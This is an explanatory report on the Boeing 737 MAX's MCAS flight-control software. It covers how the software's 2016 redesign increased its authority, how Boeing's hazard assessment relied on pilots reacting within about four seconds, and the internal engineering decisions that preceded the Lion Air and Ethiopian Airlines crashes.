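# The Boeing 737 MAX and MCAS: flight-control automation its pilots were not told about

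## The aircraft, its pitch controls and the two crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle passenger jet that entered airline service in May 2017. It is the fourth generation of the 737, a design that the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), first certified in 1967. For this generation Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. With the FAA's approval, Boeing left MCAS out of the manual that describes the aircraft's systems to its crews.

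Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi, killing all 157 on board. In both cases MCAS had acted on false readings from a sensor. The FAA grounded the MAX in the United States on 13 March 2019, after tracking data and wreckage from the second crash pointed to a link with the first (FAA, 2020). The aircraft stayed on the ground for 20 months. In *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again*, Levin (2020) described this as the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history.

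Much of what the public knows about the program comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It followed an 18-month investigation and severely criticizes Boeing and the FAA. The report draws heavily on Boeing's internal emails and presentations, which are useful evidence even if one disputes its conclusions.

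### Why Boeing put new engines on an old design

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, launched the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle jet with engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. Boeing did not at first plan to put new engines on the 737. James Albaugh, who ran its commercial airplane division, told employees in January 2011 that he doubted the company would do so and that a new small airplane, perhaps toward the end of the decade, was probably the right answer.

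American Airlines had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade. In the spring of 2011, according to press accounts cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, its chief executive told Boeing's chief executive by phone that the airline was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. In July, American announced an order for 260 A320-family aircraft, including 130 A320neos, and committed to buy 100 re-engined 737s, which Boeing had not yet formally launched. Boeing launched the program on 30 August with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft. One industry analyst estimated at the time that developing a wholly new airplane would cost about $10 billion, and re-engining the 737 about $3 billion.

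The MAX's new engines did not fit easily on the old airframe. Boeing had designed the 737 to sit low, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage into the hold by hand. The engines on the previous generation, the 737 NG (Next Generation), cleared the ground by only 17 inches, compared with 29 on Boeing's larger 757. Boeing therefore mounted the MAX's bigger engines further forward and higher on the wing, and lengthened the nose gear by about eight inches. The new engine position changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles to the airflow, and Boeing wrote MCAS to deal with that change.

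### The amended type certificate

A type certificate is the regulator's approval of an aircraft design. A manufacturer that alters an approved design can apply to amend the existing certificate instead of seeking a new one, and Boeing did so for the MAX in January 2012. The FAA granted the amended certificate on 8 March 2017. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original 737.

Even for an amendment, the FAA's Changed Product Rule requires the parts that a change affects to meet the regulations in force on the date of application, unless the manufacturer can justify an exception, for instance because compliance would be impractical. Boeing's filing listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and the 737-800, and mentioned MCAS briefly among the software changes. In July 2012 the FAA classed the MAX as a "significant product level change", so Boeing had to justify each exception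 it wanted.

One exception concerned the cockpit warnings. Most airliners certified since 1982 have a central display that lists faults and helps the crew decide which to deal with first. The 737 NG had no such display, and its alerts did not meet the current rule. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing warned that full compliance would carry considerable cost and schedule risk and significantly affect pilot training. The FAA accepted that compliance was impractical, and the MAX kept most of the older system of lights and alerts.

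Reviewers have disagreed about how much the amended certificate mattered. A special committee of the Department of Transportation asked experts whether a new certificate would have produced a safer airplane, and reported that all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this conclusion was "utterly incorrect", because a new design would have had to meet the later rules, including those on crew alerts. The engineer was right about crew alerts, because the MAX qualified for the exception only as a derivative. It is harder to say whether a new certificate would also have exposed the dangers of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from ten jurisdictions and NASA, found in October 2019 that the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule properly. It also found that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately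 address their cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or human factors.

### Five levels of differences training

The FAA decides what training pilots need in a separate process from certifying the aircraft. To command a large jet, a pilot needs a type rating, a permanent endorsement on the license for that type of aircraft. When a manufacturer brings out a new version, an FAA board compares it with the old one and sets the minimum "differences training" for pilots who already fly the type. The FAA's *Guidance for Conducting and Use of Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2013) gives the scale of training levels that applied while Boeing was developing the MAX.

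| Level | Minimum form of training | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|
| A | Self-instruction from manual pages, bulletins or handouts | Minor, with little or no change in procedure |
| B | Lectures, slides, video or computer-based tuition | Systems or procedures that a pilot can learn through instruction alone |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces a particular system | Individual tasks that call for skill as well as knowledge |
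| D | Practice on a device that can fly maneuvers in real time | Several skills that the pilot must use together |
| E | A full flight simulator or the aircraft itself | Differences so large that only a highly realistic setting will do |

The step from Level B to Level C was important for the MAX because the FAA requires pilots to practice on equipment from Level C upward, while up to Level B they only need to know about the differences. Two versions under one type certificate can share a type rating as long as the training does not exceed Level D, so Boeing could have accepted some simulator time without forcing airlines to treat the MAX as a separate type. Boeing still made Level B a design objective, for commercial reasons.

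The FAA assigns no level to a difference that does not affect flight safety or the knowledge, skills and abilities that a pilot needs. A manufacturer that persuades the board that a new system has no such effect need not teach pilots about it, even by handout. The FAA kept the five levels when it replaced the guidance with *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025).

### Elevator, stabilizer and trim

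Pitch is the up-and-down movement of an aircraft's nose. Two sets of surfaces on the tail of a 737 control it. The KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian safety investigators' final account of the Lion Air crash, describes both. The elevators, the smaller set, are at the back edge of the tailplane. When a pilot pulls the control column, the elevators tilt up, the air pushes the tail down and the nose rises. Pushing the column lowers the nose.

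The horizontal stabilizer is the tailplane, and on a 737 all of it pivots, through a range of about 17 degrees. Its angle sets the pitch the aircraft tends toward when nobody is touching the column. When the aircraft gains speed or the crew retracts the flaps, the pilot would have to push or pull on the column continuously if the stabilizer stayed where it was. Adjusting the stabilizer to remove that effort is called trimming, and an aircraft in trim flies steadily with the pilot's hands off the column.

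One electric motor normally moves the stabilizer. Each pilot can run the motor with a pair of thumb switches on the control wheel, which override any automatic command. The autopilot can also run it, and so can the Speed Trim System, an older function that works when a pilot is flying by hand, most often during takeoff and climb. The Speed Trim System moves the stabilizer nose-down as the aircraft slows and nose-up as it accelerates, to help hold the speed the pilot has set.

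The pedestal between the pilots has a large trim wheel on each side. The wheels turn whenever the stabilizer moves, so the crew can see and hear the trimming, and a pilot can also turn them by hand. Two cutout switches sit behind the thrust levers. On the MAX, moving either switch to the cutout position cuts electric power to the trim motor. This stops every automatic command but also disables the thumb switches, so the pilots can trim only by turning the wheels by hand. On the 737 NG, crews could cut off the automatic commands alone and keep trimming electrically, as the aviation engineering blog Satcom Guru (2018) explained.

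The 737 also has protective switches at the base of the control column that interrupt nose-down stabilizer trim when a pilot pulls the column back. Pilots naturally pull back against an unwanted dive, and on earlier 737s this also stopped the trim motor. Boeing had to suspend this protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to trim nose-down while a pilot was pulling back.

A badly set stabilizer is dangerous because it is so much larger than the elevator. If the stabilizer moves nose-down, the pilot can hold the nose level by pulling back, but this uses up part of the elevator's travel and makes the column heavier. Each further movement leaves the pilot less elevator, until the column is all the way back and the nose still drops. The FAA found that repeated MCAS commands could produce a mistrim that the crew "could not counter using only elevator control". The crew can then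 correct it only by moving the stabilizer back, by motor or by hand.

### What it means for pilots to supervise automation

Designers of automatic flight systems expect pilots to notice when a system goes wrong, switch it off and fly on without it, rather than approve each movement it makes. Automatic trim is a standard example. The engineering consultancy Exponent describes "runaway trim", in which a bad switch, a short circuit or a software failure drives the stabilizer past its intended position. Every aircraft with powered trim has a published procedure for this, and pilots generally have to memorize it because they may not have time to look it up. A 737 pilot can also grab the trim wheel to stop it spinning.

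The arrangement works only if the pilot recognizes the failure. On a 737 the Speed Trim System often turns the trim wheel during a normal climb, so movement alone is not a sign that anything has failed. The pilot has to judge whether the stabilizer is moving too far, or in the wrong direction, for what the aircraft is doing, and this requires some idea of which systems can move it and when. Most crews did not know that MCAS could move it. Boeing still assumed that they would deal correctly with a malfunction within three seconds, according to the Indonesian findings as summarized in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

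### Angle of attack, stall and the effect of the engines

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It differs from the angle between the nose and the horizon. An aircraft sinking with its nose level, for example, has a high angle of attack because it meets the air from below. A larger angle gives more lift up to a point, beyond which the wing stalls: the air no longer flows smoothly over it, and it loses lift. To recover, the pilot usually has to lower the nose until the air flows smoothly again. A motor called the stick shaker warns of an approaching stall by rattling the control column so loudly that the crew cannot miss it.

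The MAX measures its angle of attack with two small vanes, one on each side of the nose, which swing to line up with the airflow. Each vane sends its reading to the computer that operates the stall warning and to a unit that uses the angle to calculate airspeed and altitude. That unit also passes the angle to the flight control computers, which ran MCAS. A single faulty vane can therefore set off a false stall warning, make the captain's speed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's, and feed the same false angle to the software that moves the stabilizer.

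Accounts of how the new engines affected the aircraft differ in emphasis. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, relying largely on press reports, stressed the danger of a stall, because engine thrust tended to raise the nose further when the angle of attack was already high. It also said that pilots pulling back on the MAX's column felt the resistance decrease during the wind-up turn, a certification test maneuver that takes the aircraft to a high angle of attack. FAA rules require a smooth transition. Hydraulic actuators drive the 737's elevators, so the force a pilot feels in the column is largely artificial, but pilots still use it as a cue. If the pull becomes lighter as the wing nears a stall, a pilot can easily pull too far.

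The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) described MCAS as a part of the Speed Trim System that improves pitch handling at certain speeds and angles of attack. The KNKT said MCAS was meant to improve how force builds up on the column and to reduce the aircraft's tendency to pitch up. Its job was to make the aircraft behave acceptably as it approached a stall, so the common description of MCAS as an anti-stall system is only loosely right. Boeing's engineers first considered adding small metal vanes to the wing to redirect the airflow. When these did not solve the problem, the engineers turned to software that would move the stabilizer.

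## What MCAS did and how its power grew

MCAS ran in both of the MAX's flight control computers, but only one, the master, could act on it during a given flight. The left computer became the master when a crew powered up the aircraft, and the role then switched sides with each flight. Each computer took its angle of attack from the vane on its own side. MCAS therefore used one vane at a time and never compared it with the other, so a faulty vane could trigger MCAS on one flight and have no effect on it on the next.

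### When MCAS activated

MCAS could activate only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. It activated when the measured angle of attack rose above a threshold that varied with the aircraft's Mach number (its speed as a fraction of the speed of sound).

Airliners take off with the flaps extended, so MCAS stayed inactive at first, no matter how wrong the vane's reading was. On Lion Air 610, according to the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, the left vane read about 20 degrees higher than the right throughout the flight, and the captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted off the runway. The first automatic nose-down command came only after the crew retracted the flaps.

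In principle, a crew could have removed one of the conditions by extending the flaps again or engaging the autopilot, but they would have had to know that the conditions existed. The autopilot also engages only when the pilots are putting little or no force on the controls, so a pilot pulling hard on the column to hold the nose up could not engage it.

### The command, the interruption and the reset

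When MCAS activated, it used the trim motor to move the stabilizer nose-down at about 0.27 degrees per second, faster than the older Speed Trim function. The size of the command depended on the angle of attack and the Mach number. The maximum was 0.6 degrees at high speed and 2.5 degrees at low speed, because the same stabilizer movement has more effect in faster airflow. The FAA found that MCAS added the same increment even when the stabilizer was already far out of trim.

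Boeing expected MCAS to act when a pilot pulled the aircraft to an unusually steep angle to the airflow. MCAS would trim the nose down, then return the stabilizer to its original position once the maneuver was over and the angle had dropped below a second threshold. With a vane reading 20 degrees too high, the measured angle stayed above that threshold even after the nose had come down, so MCAS did not return the stabilizer.

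The pilots could stop or reverse an MCAS command at any moment with the thumb switches on the control wheel. Doing so also reset MCAS, and the FAA noted that a trim input "of any duration" was enough. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS issued a new command.

A pilot who held the column back without using the thumb switches would therefore face only one command, while a pilot who pressed the switch for a second would recover a fraction of a degree and, five seconds later, get another command of up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing had assumed that pilots would keep trimming until the column needed no force, so each new command would start from an aircraft in trim.

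Pulling the column did not interrupt MCAS. The cutout switches did, at the price of the pilots' own electric trim.

The aircraft also had a limited defense against bad data. Its computers monitored the electrical circuits in each vane and discarded a signal when they detected a fault. This may explain a June 2016 exchange that the House Transportation Committee found in Boeing's emails. One engineer asked what would happen if the angle of attack was faulty, and another replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately". That would be right for a broken circuit, but a miscalibrated vane can send an electrically sound signal that is 20 degrees off, and MCAS could not detect that error.

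### The handling rules and the "anti-stall" label

FAA rules govern how hard a pilot must pull to maneuver a large aircraft. One measure is stick force per g, the extra pull on the column needed for each additional unit of load. In a wind-up turn, a test maneuver, the pilot banks and steadily tightens the turn, which increases both the load and the angle of attack. The required pull should keep growing as the turn tightens, but MAX pilots felt the column go slack.

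Boeing's early tests and analysis indicated that the new engines and their casings would probably leave the MAX short of these requirements. MCAS could restore the missing force by moving the stabilizer to push the nose down, so that the pilot had to pull harder to hold the same turn. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, JATR (2019), whose members included regulators from Canada and Europe, regarded this as a new use of the stabilizer. In a passage that the House Transportation Committee quoted, the panel wrote that MCAS used the stabilizer "to change the column force feel, not trim the aircraft".

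People have long argued over whether to call a system like MCAS stall protection. The trade publication AIN (2018) used the term about two weeks after the Lion Air crash, explaining that Boeing's engineers had been dealing with the different stall characteristics that came with larger and heavier engines. Two years later, the FAA's technical advisory board instead said that Boeing added MCAS to keep the MAX's handling consistent with that of earlier 737s.

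The design of MCAS is evidence against calling it a stall-protection system. It did not operate when the flaps were extended or the autopilot was engaged, although an aircraft can stall in either condition. The stick shaker warned of a stall, and recovery was up to the pilot.

Boeing's own papers give the label "anti-stall system" some support, though. The presentation that proposed the 2016 redesign was titled "737 MAX / Stall Characteristics – Mitigation", and JATR linked the low-speed extension of MCAS to compliance with stall-related requirements. The original version is best described as a handling aid for hard maneuvers at high speed. The version Boeing delivered did that and also helped the aircraft meet the rules on how it must behave near a stall. The label is still misleading if it suggests that MCAS could detect a stall or get the aircraft out of one.

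### The redesign of March 2016

As first designed, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees and worked only at high speed. According to press reporting that the House Transportation Committee cited, it also activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force exceeded set values. The g-force condition gave some protection against a faulty angle-of-attack vane, although Boeing may not have intended it to. An aircraft in level flight experiences 1 g, so a false angle-of-attack reading alone would not have activated MCAS.

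Boeing's test pilots then found that the MAX did not handle well as it neared a stall at lower speeds, so engineers extended MCAS to cover this. A slow approach to a stall happens at close to 1 g, so the new version could not require a high g-force to activate, and the delivered control law did not use g-force as an input. MCAS also had to move the stabilizer further, because each degree of movement has less effect in slower airflow. The engineers raised the limit on that movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

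From its neutral position, the stabilizer can move 4.2 degrees nose-down before it reaches a mechanical stop. A single MCAS command could use one seventh of that travel under the first design and about 60 percent under the new one. The redesign made each command roughly four times as large and also removed the condition that had kept a faulty vane from triggering MCAS in ordinary flight.

Engineers presented the change to the program's senior leaders in Everett, Washington, on 30 March 2016. Keith Leverkuhn, the general manager of the MAX program, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved it. In an email two days later, a Boeing manager described the MCAS update as a response to "a special case of high altitude, flaps up stall characteristics". Teal told the House Transportation Committee's staff in 2020 that when he approved the change, he had not known that MCAS relied on a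 single vane or that it could activate repeatedly.

Boeing required that MCAS have no "objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" and not interfere with recovery from a dive. A repeating command of this size could easily break these requirements, and the Committee concluded that MCAS had violated both in the two accidents.

### The test flight of June 2016

The repeated commands came up in flight testing within three months. On 13 June 2016, a Boeing test pilot flying a low-speed maneuver noticed that MCAS was countering his attempts to trim. An engineer who looked at the data wrote of the system's "ratchiness", said it was making the aircraft oscillate, and recommended that Boeing log it as a "squawk", the industry's word for a reported airplane problem.

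Another engineer asked whether this was a safety issue or a certification issue. A colleague replied on 20 June that it was probably not a safety issue, except that a pilot struggling against MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". This is essentially what happened in both accidents.

Two days later, a group met to discuss the squawk. According to the minutes, at 13 percent above stall speed MCAS was removing whatever trim the pilot put in. The group decided to raise the angle of attack at which MCAS activated, so that it would stay inactive at that speed. The minutes described this as an "easy fix" that needed no further flight testing.

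The fix was reasonable for an aircraft with working vanes, since it kept MCAS from activating in a part of the flight where the pilot had no use for it. But it didn't change the reset, and a vane reading 20 degrees too high could still exceed the new threshold. The group discussed a false high reading and decided that other systems would be reacting to the same failure, that MCAS was "small in comparison", and that no redesign was needed. Boeing later told the House Transportation Committee that its experts and pilots had expected crews to manage repeated activation with well-understood techniques.

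### The version on the KC-46 tanker

Boeing had already built a system called MCAS for the KC-46A Pegasus, a US Air Force refueling tanker based on the 767 airliner. The House Transportation Committee used an Air Force factsheet and press reports to list the main differences between the tanker's MCAS and the MAX's.

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors in use | At least two | One on each flight |
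| Repetition | One stabilizer movement per activation | A new command after each trim input by the pilot, while the reading stayed high |
| Authority | Limited enough for pilots to counteract more easily | Up to 2.5 degrees per command |
| Effect of pulling back | Deactivated MCAS | None |

The comparison shows that Boeing knew how to build a more cautious version, but the company could not necessarily have moved the tanker's software to the MAX unchanged. On the MAX, MCAS had to add nose-down trim during a wind-up turn, when the pilot is pulling back the whole time, so a system that switched off at the first pull would have been useless.

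The other three features (a second sensor, a single activation and a limit on the total movement) are compatible with a wind-up turn, and Boeing included versions of all three when it repaired the software after the accidents. Boeing had not needed a second sensor for certification because its hazard assessment had rated a false activation below the severity level that would have required one.

### How the mistrim builds up

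At 0.27 degrees a second, a full command of 2.5 degrees takes a little over nine seconds, close to the NTSB's figure of 10 seconds for the first command on Lion Air 610.

The pilots' thumb switches moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did. With the flaps up, they ran the motor at a reduced rate, roughly 0.2 degrees a second based on the stabilizer positions recorded on the same flight. A pilot therefore had to hold the switch for about 12.5 seconds to undo a full MCAS command, a third longer than the command had lasted.

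If each command moves the stabilizer by *c* degrees and the pilot undoes a fraction *f* of that movement before releasing the trim switch, the mistrim after *n* cycles is *n* × *c* × (1 − *f*). For example, if the pilot undoes 60 percent of each 2.5-degree command, which takes 7.5 seconds on the switch, each cycle adds one degree of mistrim. The table shows the results for an aircraft whose stabilizer starts 5 degrees from the nose-down stop, about where the Lion Air captain was keeping it. The calculations are based on the assumption that every command runs to its full length and that the pilot starts trimming as soon as it ends.

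| Command | Starts at | Mistrim at end of command | Mistrim after the pilot trims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 seconds | 2.5° | 1.0° |
| 2 | 22 seconds | 3.5° | 2.0° |
| 3 | 44 seconds | 4.5° | 3.0° |
| 4 | 65 seconds | 5.0°, at the stop after 73 seconds | – |

This pilot does more than half of what Boeing expected, and the stabilizer still reaches the stop in a little over a minute. If the pilot presses the switch for only one second after each command, it reaches the stop in about 32 seconds. A pilot who fully reverses every command accumulates no mistrim but holds the switch nearly half the time.

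The same calculation with a limit of 0.6 degrees shows how much the redesign mattered. Each command would last about two seconds, and a pilot who undid 60 percent of it would leave about a quarter of a degree of mistrim. After eight such cycles, which take 73 seconds, the mistrim would be just under 2 degrees. The column would be heavy and the fault annoying, but the crew would have much more time to work out what was wrong.

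Well before the stabilizer reaches the stop, the aircraft becomes very hard to hold. FAA rules allow for a two-handed pull of up to 75 pounds for a short time, and 10 pounds for a long time. On Lion Air 610, the first officer was pulling with 65 pounds when the stabilizer was 2.9 degrees from the stop, 82 pounds at 1.3 degrees and 93 pounds at 0.3 degrees. These figures are a rough guide because the force also depends on speed. They suggest the pilot in the table would need to pull with more than 75 pounds during the second command, about half a minute after the first began.

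The stabilizer positions recorded on that flight also provide a check on the method. In one cycle, the captain countered a six-second command with nine seconds of nose-up trim, which left the stabilizer slightly further from the stop than before. Later, after he had handed over control, there were four commands totaling 23 seconds, and the first officer applied about eight seconds of nose-up trim. At the two rates, the stabilizer should have moved about 4.6 degrees toward the stop. It actually moved 5.1 degrees, from 5.4 to 0.3, in about 47 seconds.

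## How the safety analysis relied on pilots to stop a failure

Boeing's formal safety analysis never worked through a series of MCAS commands like the one above, because the company assumed that a pilot would deal with the first command within seconds. Boeing was relying on the pilot as the backup for a broken sensor. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union in November 2018 that MCAS did not have a single point of failure, because the "function and trained pilot are part of the system".

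### The hazard grades

Before the FAA certifies an airliner, the manufacturer has to identify what could go wrong with each function and grade the result as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A catastrophic failure is one the FAA would expect to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft, and the manufacturer has to show that it is extremely improbable. Less severe failures may happen more often and need less protection.

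Boeing graded a false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). This meant that the probability of the failure had to be "remote", and that Boeing expected it to reduce control or redundancy somewhat, or give the crew some extra work, but not to cause the loss of the aircraft.

A failure's severity rating depends on the crew as well as the machine, so the same fault can get a worse rating if the pilots don't know about it. In May 2014, Boeing staff discussed whether to warn pilots if MCAS stopped working. "With annunciation, failure is minor," the meeting notes read. "Without annunciation, failure is major."

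In 2012, Boeing considered a separate warning light for MCAS but instead added the warning to the existing Speed Trim failure light. A separate light would not have helped the accident crews, as John Hamilton, chief engineer of Boeing's commercial airplane division, explained at an October 2019 hearing (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020). The light would have shown that MCAS had failed, but in the accidents MCAS had not failed and was operating on false data.

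The grade for a false activation depended even more on the crew. A false activation would add to the pilots' workload if they recognized it and stopped it in time, but it could destroy the aircraft if they did not. Boeing therefore had to decide how pilots would respond before it could choose a grade.

### Why one sensor was acceptable

The FAA holds that no single broken part should cause a catastrophe, a principle the House Transportation Committee quoted from guidance for smaller aircraft. Hamilton told the hearing that the corresponding rule for airliners allows single-point failures, depending on the hazard category. Boeing could not have relied on one unchecked vane if it had graded a false activation as catastrophic, but the major grade allowed it to do so if the vane was reliable enough.

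Angle-of-attack vanes stick out near the nose, where birds and jetways can hit them. The Committee cited a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases of damage on US aircraft since the early 1990s, and a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of vanes that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. US airliners fly many millions of hours a year, so these counts do not prove that the vane was too unreliable for a major grade, but Boeing could expect some MAX crews to encounter a false reading over the decades the fleet would fly.

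The grade also meant that Boeing had to do less analysis. According to findings on the Lion Air crash published by AirInsight, an aviation analysis site, only a hazardous or catastrophic grade would have required two further studies. One is a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers trace the consequences of each possible failure. The other is a fault tree analysis, in which they start from a bad outcome and work back to its causes.

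Engineers who traced the effects of a false vane reading through the aircraft would have found that it could set off the stick shaker and make the speed and altitude displays disagree, as well as trigger MCAS. Indonesian investigators concluded that more rigorous analysis could have identified significant problems with the design, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### The four-second assumption

Boeing told the NTSB that it made the same assumptions about pilots on all its models. It assumed that pilots would readily notice an unwanted stabilizer movement from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier column. They could return to level flight with the column alone, without exceptional skill or strength, and would promptly use trim to remove the extra force. If the movement continued, they would recognize a runaway stabilizer and follow the memorized procedure, which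 was to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, move the stabilizer trim switches to cutout and trim by hand.

FAA guidance supported much of this reliance on pilots. The agency's flight test guide let manufacturers assume that a pilot would immediately relieve heavy control forces, so such forces "are not considered to exist for any significant duration". Guidance on autopilots and related systems allowed a pilot about four seconds to recognize a runaway and respond. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, confirmed at the October 2019 hearing that Boeing had used the four-second figure for MCAS.

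Some accounts give three seconds instead. The JATR panel separated the time to recognize a fault from the time to react to it and put the reaction at three seconds, so the longer figure probably includes a second for recognition. The panel found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on either time, and added that pilots in real accidents may take significantly longer. A 2016 dissertation that the House Transportation Committee cited found that startled pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities.

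Another problem with treating MCAS as runaway trim was that Boeing expected pilots to recognize a runaway by its continuous movement, but MCAS stopped whenever the pilot trimmed and started again five seconds later. Each correction would have seemed to work to a pilot who had never heard of MCAS. Knowing about the system would at least have given the pilot a reason to expect another command.

### The simulator test of November 2012

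On 1 November 2012, more than three years before the redesign, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues about recent simulator sessions in which test pilots had faced a runaway stabilizer during a wind-up turn. One pilot, helped by "teamwork", recognized the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switch, had less help trimming the nose up by hand, and found the condition "catastrophic".

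The engineer then asked whether to grade the failure as hazardous, on the assumption that training and knowledge of the system would make pilots respond quickly enough, or as catastrophic, because some pilots might not recognize it in time. The House Transportation Committee took "the system" to mean MCAS. If so, the argument for the lower grade relied partly on knowledge that Boeing later kept out of the pilots' manual.

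Boeing chose the lower grade, hazardous, and its engineers recorded the result in a coordination sheet, an internal document setting out the requirements for MCAS. They wrote that the failure was hazardous if pilots were trained to recognize the runaway and worked well together, and that a typical reaction took about four seconds. If the reaction took more than 10 seconds, the failure was catastrophic "due to the inability to arrest the airplane overspeed", meaning that the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. The hazardous grade was for a wind-up turn, which airline pilots do not normally fly. For normal flight, Boeing used the major grade, one step lower.

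Boeing repeated the finding almost word for word in six versions of the sheet between July 2015 and June 2018, the last of them issued more than a year after the MAX entered service. Boeing has found no record of giving any of the six to the FAA. The version dated 30 March 2016, the day of the meeting that approved the redesign, listed the new limit of 2.5 degrees alongside reaction times from tests of the earlier design.

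Hamilton's "typical" reaction time of four seconds needs some caution, because the 2012 email describes only two pilots, one fast and one slow. Others may have taken part, since he told the hearing that Boeing had looked at the 10-second case and had also taken the failure "into the simulator with pilots". But even a reliable average would not have answered the engineer's question, which was about pilots who react slowly. Thousands of pilots would fly the MAX, and some would eventually react too slowly for a design that was safe only for the typical pilot.

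The test is also limited evidence against MCAS, because the pilots were in a steep, tightening turn and the stabilizer kept moving until they cut its power. MCAS as then designed would have stopped after 0.6 degrees. But the slow pilot was a professional in a session meant to assess this kind of failure, and still took more than twice as long as Boeing assumed an airline pilot would need.

### Stabilizer travel after four and ten seconds

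The table shows how far the stabilizer would move before the pilot reacted, at the MCAS rate of 0.27 degrees a second. The last column is for a runaway that continues until the pilot stops it, like the one in the 2012 test. The eight-second row uses the reaction time that the Committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, cited from the Indonesian report on Lion Air.

| Pilot reacts after | First MCAS design, limit 0.6° | Delivered MCAS, limit 2.5° | Runaway with no limit |
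|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.6° | 1.1° | 1.1° |
| 8 seconds | 0.6° | 2.2° | 2.2° |
| 10 seconds | 0.6° | 2.5° | 2.7° |

Under the first design, a single false command ended after about two seconds, so the stabilizer moved no further if the pilot took ten seconds to respond than if the pilot took four. In the delivered version, a pilot who took ten seconds would have more than twice as much mistrim to correct as one who took four.

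A full command from the delivered version of MCAS also moved the stabilizer almost as far as a ten-second runaway. MCAS could use its full 2.5 degrees only at low speed, so the two cases were not equally dangerous. Still, the redesign gave Boeing good reason to re-examine the slow pilot reaction recorded in its files.

### What Boeing left out of its tests

For the hazard assessment, Boeing moved the stabilizer in a simulator at the speed and for the duration of an MCAS command and had pilots respond. They saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study how pilots responded to the movement, whatever had caused it.

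The simulator therefore did not reproduce the other effects of a bad vane. On both accident flights, and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the stick shaker was vibrating the captain's column and the crew had warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Each of these could suggest a different problem and send the pilots to a different checklist. Boeing had measured how quickly pilots recognize a moving stabilizer when little else is wrong, then used that result to assess a failure that would always come with other alarms.

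Boeing listed further gaps in a presentation to the FAA on 17 December 2018, seven weeks after the Lion Air crash. Its engineers had identified a false angle-of-attack reading as a possible failure but had not analyzed it, relying on "engineering judgment". They had also considered the loss of one vane followed by a false reading from the other, but did not try it in the simulator because they considered it extremely improbable. A single false reading, which was far more likely, was enough to activate MCAS.

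Engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated MCAS activation and judged it no worse than a single activation. Their reasoning was in an email summarizing a June 2016 meeting, and Boeing acknowledged that the formal certification documents did not include it. The judgment holds only if the pilot fully corrects every MCAS command. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations without any correction.

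The coordination sheets also show that Boeing assessed the runaway only in wind-up turns and did not test recovery from a dive with the stabilizer out of trim, which the accident crews eventually had to attempt.

After the 2016 redesign, Boeing reconsidered how severe a false activation of MCAS would be, but not which failures could cause one. According to the NTSB, pilots evaluated the change in a motion simulator, and Boeing concluded that the hazard grades should stay the same. But Boeing had finished its analysis of single and multiple failures before the redesign and did not repeat it. Its hazard table also still used the earlier limits on stabilizer movement to describe an MCAS failure.

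### The engineers' questions

On 17 December 2015, an engineer in Boeing's stability and control group emailed colleagues to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor, or whether the software checked the reading. Hamilton told the hearing that he had since spoken to the engineer. He said the question had gone through Boeing's normal process and the company had determined that a single sensor was reliable enough for the hazard category.

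Using one sensor was considered acceptable because its failure was rated only "major", and that rating depended on the assumption that pilots would stop the failure quickly. Measuring the sensor's reliability could show how often pilots would have to do this, but not whether they could.

The same engineer flagged the repeated commands after the June 2016 test flight. Colleagues answered the questions that followed by saying that MCAS would shut down if its data were faulty and that the repetition was probably not a safety issue.

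The minutes of the 22 June review meeting, which decided against a redesign, list the stick shaker among the other systems that would react to a false high reading. Boeing's specialists therefore knew that a bad vane would set off the stick shaker at the same time as MCAS. They took this as a reason to worry less about MCAS, but the stick shaker was more alarming and could also delay the crew in noticing what MCAS was doing.

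When Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign, he did not know about the single vane, the repeated commands or the ten-second reaction. He told the House Transportation Committee that he learned of the ten-second reaction only while preparing for his interview in May 2020. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, had not known about it either.

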